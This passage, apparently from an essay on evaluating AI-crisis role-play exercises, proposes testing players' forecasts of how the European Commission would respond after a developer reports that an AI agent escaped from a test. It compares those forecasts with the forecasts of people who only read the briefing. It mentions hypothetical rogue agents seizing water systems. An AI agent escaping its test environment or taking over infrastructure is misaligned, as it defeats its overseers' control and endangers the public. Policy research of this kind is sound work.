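How soon a forecast can be tested depends on the crisis it covers. A forecast of what the government does after rogue agents seize the country's water systems cannot be tested unless that happens. Smaller incidents are better for testing forecasts, and the events of 2026 suggest that they may be fairly common. The organisers could ask whether the European Commission will send questions, open a formal investigation, restrict the model or take no public action within 60 days after a developer next reports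 that an agent escaped from a test.

They should ask the same question of people who have read the briefing but haven't played, and of forecasters who have seen only the Commission's past decisions. If the players' probabilities score no better than those of the people who only read the briefing, the two hours of role-play did not improve their forecasts, though the players may still have learned whom to contact.
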